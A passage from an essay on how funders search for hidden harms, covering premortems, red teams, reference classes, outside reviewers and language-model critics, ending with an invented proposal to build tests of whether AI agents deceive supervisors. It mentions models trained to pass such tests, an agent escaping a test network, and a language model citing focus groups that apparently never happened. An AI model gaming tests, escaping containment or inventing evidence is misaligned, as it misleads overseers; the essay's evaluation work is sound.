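An obvious objection to checking only the leader is that a runner-up nobody has checked can end up ranked first. In the funder's example, the runner-up averages 6 points after allowing for hidden harm. If it has the same 14.6% chance of a 20-point harm, its score before that allowance is 8.9. If a full check of the leader finds only a minor harm of 2 points, the leader is worth 8. A funder who compares that with 8.9 will switch to the runner-up and lose 2 points on average. Any harm between 1.1 and 4 points would cause the same mistake.

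To avoid this, the funder could check the runner-up just as thoroughly before switching to it, or at least compare the leader with 6. The runner-up needs checking only if the leader fails, and the leader passes a perfect check 85% of the time. If the leader does fail, checking the runner-up is worth about 1.6, because the funder could keep the money if the runner-up also proved harmful.

Another objection is that looking only for harm favours the status quo. Evaluators can always imagine one more way for a project to go wrong, and they seldom examine what happens if nobody acts. Suppose the leading option is the only candidate. If evaluators treat doing nothing as worth 0, they should search for harms for about six weeks. But if the problem is getting worse and doing nothing is really worth −5, avoiding a harmful project gains only 5 points instead of 10, and they should search for about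 two weeks.

Fixed safety standards can also make a search too long. If a committee required the chance of harm to fall to 1% in the original example, the evaluators would need almost six more weeks. The extra search would avoid about 0.3 points of expected harm but lose about 0.5 points. The committee might still be right if it thought the harm could be much worse than 20 points, but it would need to say so and change the estimate.

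Delay may matter most in AI, where a project can become obsolete while evaluators are still studying it. In the funder's example, a project whose value halves every six months loses about 0.2 points a week. If the evaluators' time adds another 0.1, the weekly loss is 0.3 points, and the search should last only about two and a half weeks.

Fast progress doesn't always favour less scrutiny, though. It can make old checks unreliable, as when AISI relied on a judgment about internet access that it had made for earlier models. AI could also help evaluators work faster. If the weekly cost and the speed of the search both tripled, the evaluators should still keep searching until the chance of harm was about 3%, but they would reach that point in less than three weeks.

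A funder can also avoid some of the delay by paying in stages and continuing to look for harms after the work begins. This suits a training programme, which the funder can close after a bad first year. It works much less well for a new AI technique, which nobody can withdraw once other developers have copied it. The search for harms then has to come before publication, even if the project could otherwise start immediately.

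## Which checks find harmful pathways

The eight-week search in the funder's example was based on evaluators finding an existing harm at a rate of 0.2 per week. If they found harms only a quarter as fast, they should stop after about three and a half weeks, with a 12.5% chance of harm remaining instead of 3%. The value of extra scrutiny therefore depends on the kind of check. Some checks can reveal harms nobody had thought of, while others mostly correct the weight evaluators give to a known harm.

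### Premortems

In a premortem, people assume that a project has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method. In the version in *The Pre-Mortem* (Klein, 2003), the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has been a complete disaster. Each person then privately writes down every reason they can think of. The team next goes round the table, starting with the project manager, and records one reason at a time until the lists run out (Collins, *The premortem*). The manager uses the result to strengthen the plan. The exercise takes about an hour.

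A premortem can bring out what someone in the room already knows. In one of Klein's examples, a team member who had been silent pointed out that software for planning air campaigns wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers had been reluctant to mention a shortcut that would help.

Advocates of the method usually cite a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when they imagined that it might. Certainty mattered more than whether the event was in the past or the future. The experimenters didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein later wrote that the technique improves people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons by 30%, but, as Collins notes, the experiment didn't measure that.

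The best evidence that premortems find real risks is a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to small teams. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new type of fuse, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The plan came from a real project, so a panel of experts could check which teams had foreseen the problems that surprised the original planners. Premortem teams foresaw more of these problems and found more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible.

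Most other tests measured confidence. In a 2010 experiment with 178 students, a premortem lowered confidence in a flu lockdown plan about twice as much as listing the plan's disadvantages did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also found a drop in confidence, and groups did no better than individuals, but each of its experiments had only about 50 students.

Lower confidence is useful only if it leads people to find or fix something. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved word puzzles. Premortems made people less confident, but also more likely to blame their imagined failures on luck, the weather or other things outside their control. They did no more to improve their results than people who hadn't done a premortem. These findings may differ from the torpedo experiment's because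 the participants were individuals thinking about their own performance. Teams of Army cadets, by contrast, made fewer fouls in timed field exercises after a premortem than after a standard military review.

Asking for a longer list of failures may not help. Sanna and Schwarz, in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure in an exam. The students' confidence depended on how easily the thoughts came to mind as well as on what the thoughts were. Someone who struggles to think of a twelfth way to fail may conclude that failure is unlikely.

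The standard premortem question, "Why did the project fail?", can also miss hidden harm, because a project can do harm by succeeding. Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats very well but increased patients' risk of death. A funder should therefore also ask people to imagine that the project met all its targets but left the world worse off, and to explain how.

Premortems can't reveal harms that no participant can imagine, and they encourage false alarms, since people have to explain a failure that may never happen. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) used premortems quietly in government, with a trusted group and no written record. They worried about leaks and about participants using the exercise to weaken a strategy. Secrecy may make people more candid, but later evaluators can't tell which pathways the group examined.

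### Red teams

A red team is a group of people assigned to look for flaws in a plan. In 2023 GiveWell set one up to examine its own recommendations of four charities, which had brought those charities over a billion dollars. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) explains that about five researchers worked full-time for two weeks on each charity. Most had little experience of the programme they were examining, so they started without strong views. Colleagues who knew more answered their questions, and one to four outside experts commented on each programme.

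The team found 14 issues. GiveWell classed four as mistakes it should already have dealt with. It had known about the other ten but given them low priority. The table lists some results from GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, a follow-up from December 2025.

| Finding | Unseen, or known but misjudged? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Figures for deaths and disease came from a single source | Misjudged | About $34 million in grants added and $14 million withheld |
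| More children would have bed nets anyway than GiveWell assumed | Misjudged | Net campaigns 20–25% less cost-effective, but no grants changed |
| Vaccination might fall when cash payments to parents stop | Known but set aside | Programme 10–30% less cost-effective in new states |
| One type of net might increase malaria where people also use certain insecticide sprays | Apparently unseen | GiveWell adjusts its models where it has specific evidence |

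GiveWell estimates that the red team led to about $37 million in grants it wouldn't otherwise have made, and prevented about $20 million in grants it would have made, out of roughly $340 million. Most of the change in both directions came from using several sources for disease figures. For example, GiveWell directed over $29 million to malaria programmes in Chad, where it had underestimated the malaria burden, and decided not to renew a mosquito net campaign in a Nigerian state where it had overestimated the burden.

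These are GiveWell's own guesses about what it would otherwise have done, but few funders have published anything as concrete. They suggest that this red team was better at correcting weights than at finding overlooked harms. The team also found more reasons to give money than to withhold it, although GiveWell had asked it how GiveWell could be wrong.

The red team still missed signs of substantial publication bias in the combined trials behind GiveWell's vitamin A estimates, which someone later reported to GiveWell. Such bias means that unfavourable results were probably missing. None of the four programmes turned out to be harmful overall, so the exercise can't show whether a red team would detect one that was. It also took about 40 weeks of staff time, not counting colleagues' help, which is too much for every project on a long list.

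### Comparison with past projects

Evaluators can estimate a project's risk of harm from the record of similar projects, without working out how the harm would happen. They choose a class of past projects and use the share that did more harm than good as a starting estimate for the new one. That share reflects even harms that nobody would have predicted, provided somebody noticed them afterwards.

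For example, evaluators might add up every harm they can think of and put a project's chance of being harmful at 5%. If 3 out of 20 similar projects were harmful, the rate is 15%, and the gap suggests that the evaluators have missed or underweighted something. But they don't learn which pathway is responsible, so they can lower the project's estimate but can't redesign the project to avoid the harm.

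Imagining the worst is a poor substitute for this comparison. In research by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) and others on why people underestimate how long tasks take, students predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible, and more than half still missed those dates. Records of past projects can correct such errors if the errors are consistent, as they have been in estimates of railway costs.

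GiveWell has begun to review its past grants. One review concluded that a vitamin A programme in Nigeria had been much less cost-effective than first estimated, partly because more children were getting supplements through routine health services. GiveWell had missed a reduction in benefit rather than a harm, but a funder could look for harms in the same way.

Comparison with past projects is weakest where AI funders most need it. A new strategy may not closely resemble any past project, and the result can change depending on which past projects are chosen for comparison. There are also few records of harm from AI safety grants, and small samples can mislead. If 10% of projects of a given type are harmful, there is a 12% chance that a sample of 20 contains no harmful projects.

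### Outside reviewers

Outsiders can question assumptions that a whole team shares. For its red-teaming exercise, GiveWell gave experts its analysis and asked which claims seemed wrong and why. Two experts from organisations that work on malaria suggested that GiveWell's assumptions about how long bed nets last were too optimistic or out of date. The following year, GiveWell's staff spent 240 days at conferences and on site visits, up from 60. GiveWell thinks this contact helped it avoid making about $4 million in grants.

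But people who depend on a funder may not be frank with it. GiveWell worried that other funders and charities might exaggerate how much a programme needed GiveWell's money, so it paid an outside researcher to ask them instead.

A reviewer with opposing views has more reason to look for mistakes. The Happier Lives Institute, a smaller charity evaluator that focuses on wellbeing, has often compared its conclusions with GiveWell's. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) credits the institute with identifying issues in GiveWell's analysis of deworming. The report also found a problem with the institute's own work. When Giving What We Can updated the institute's evaluation of the Against Malaria Foundation with assumptions from a more recent evaluation of another charity, the foundation looked substantially more cost-effective. Critics can make errors too, so a funder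 should check their claims before dropping a project.

Outside reviewers can reveal unseen harms and correct the weights given to different considerations, because they may know different facts and have different stakes in the answer. They will miss harms that depend on information they can't see, or that follow from an assumption shared by the whole field. The evidence for outside review is mostly individual successes, so it doesn't show how often a reviewer would find a harm that exists.

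### Language models as critics

A language model can criticise every project on a list for very little money. In 2025 GiveWell tried this on six of its grantmaking areas (*What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research*, 2025). GiveWell first had a model summarise the academic literature, then prompted it to list 20 to 30 possible criticisms, discard those already in GiveWell's report, and choose the 15 most important. GiveWell's researchers then reviewed the results. Each area took about 75 minutes of human work.

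About 85% of the criticisms rested on misunderstandings or seemed unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that around 30% were useful, up from 15%. The researchers thought 17 criticisms across the six areas were worth investigating, six of which were new to them.

Several of the other 11 described harmful pathways. For example, free chlorine dispensers might discourage officials from building piped water systems, and malnutrition programmes might draw health workers away from other care. GiveWell had already thought of these harms but hadn't included them in the material it gave the models, so they are an informal test of whether a model can identify a harm that a document leaves out. In these cases it could, but the model supported its point about piped water with focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that apparently never took place.

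In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI systems by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of them for about 30 cents per paper, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. For the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. For example, no system flagged the deletion of a paper's statement that it had reported all its measures.

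This pattern is worrying because overlooked harms are also omissions. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found something similar in instruction files for AI coding agents, which are closer to plans than scientific papers are. Missing content accounted for 25% of human reviewers' comments but only 5% of AI reviewers' comments. In a separate test, three AI reviewers each reproduced between 1% and 4% of 1,912 concerns raised by human reviewers, though the scoring was strict.

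If a critic that detects 71% of harms found none, a 30% chance of harm would fall to 11%, but if the critic detected only 4%, the chance would fall only to 29%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for harms of AI strategies. A funder could estimate it by planting known harms in old proposals, or deleting them from old evaluations, and counting how many a critic finds.

AI reviewers find flaws that human reviewers miss. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. About a quarter of the points made by AI reviewers were ones that no human reviewer had raised. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60% were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best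 human reviewer. These errors often came from unfamiliarity with a subfield's methods or from losing track of long documents.

The false alarm rate varies with the task. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on papers without planted errors. In most cases, fewer than 10% of their flags were clearly false, but on machine learning papers three systems had rates between 11.5% and 23%. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers confirmed 263 of 316 mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in published papers, so 17% were false alarms. GiveWell's 85% figure isn't comparable, because it includes criticisms that were true but wouldn't have changed anything.

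Instructions also matter. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that telling two older open models to verify a paper's claims raised their error detection rate from 12% to 22%. All these results come from models that are no longer the best available, so current ones may do better. The tests on psychology papers and instruction files are still a reason to ask explicitly what a proposal leaves out, as GiveWell did.

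Using several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent votes, because the judges made many of the same errors. If each critic misses a harm 40% of the time, nine independent critics would all miss it about 0.03% of the time, but two would both miss it 16% of the time. In Kim and colleagues' study, pairs of AI reviewers shared 21% of their points, compared with 3% for pairs of humans.

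Researchers know less about the mistakes that models share with people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also describes an audit of 340 statistical claims in which a model and a human agreed on 86%. A check of the disagreements found errors on both sides. It couldn't reveal mistakes that both had made, and overlooking a harm that everyone else also overlooks is a mistake of this kind.

### The procedure applied to one proposal

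In this invented example, a group asks a funder for money to build and publish tests of whether AI agents deceive their supervisors. The project ranks first on the funder's list, and a programme to train researchers ranks second. If nothing went wrong, the tests would do 13 points of good.

The evaluators start by listing possible harmful pathways. The applicants hold a premortem, in which they imagine that the intervention failed, and also that it succeeded but made the world worse, and explain how each happened. A critic of AI testing and a language model each make their own list without seeing the applicants' list. The evaluators merge the lists and record what anyone has done to examine each pathway.

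| Harmful pathway | How evaluators examined it | Chance | Damage | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers train models to pass the published tests | Not yet examined | 20% | 8 | 1.6 |
| A good result makes a company release a model too soon | Interviews with the critic and two developers | 15% | 10 | 1.5 |
| An agent attacks real systems during a test | A red team tried to escape the test network | 2% | 20 | 0.4 |
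| The project hires people away from better work | Calls to their current employers | 30% | 3 | 0.9 |
| Something nobody has listed | Comparison with past testing projects | 10% | 10 | 1.0 |

The pathway that nobody has examined gets a guess of 20%, because a blank would count as zero. The record should also include dates and the AI models involved, so that people notice when a check is out of date, as AISI's judgment about internet access was.

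The expected damage is 5.4 points, which leaves the project worth 7.6. The evaluators then examine the training programme with the same critics for the same amount of time, and value it at 6 after allowing for its harms. They do the same for any other project close enough to overtake the leader.

One check remains, which is to find out how often developers trained on similar tests in the past. This pathway is already on the list, so the check can only correct its weight. Before starting, the funder works out which results would change the decision. At a chance of 40%, the project would be worth 6, the same as the training programme. But the applicants could also keep the tests private. If that cut the chance to 5% and the benefit to 11 points, because fewer developers would use the tests, the project would be worth 6.8. The funder therefore writes down this rule:

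- If the chance is below 30%, fund the project and let the applicants publish the tests.
- If it is above 30%, ask them to keep the tests private.
- If it is above 40% and they insist on publishing, fund the training programme instead.

The evaluators might then find that developers had trained on five of ten similar tests, and that their models passed without becoming more honest elsewhere. The evaluators would raise their estimate of the chance to about 50%, and the funder would ask for private tests.

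Writing the rule first makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. CAST's safety board similarly set a threshold for harm before the first patient enrolled. The funder should still act on harms that the rule doesn't mention, which the researchers who tested lorcainide failed to do. If the evaluators discover a new pathway, they should add it to the table and check whether the training programme has it too.
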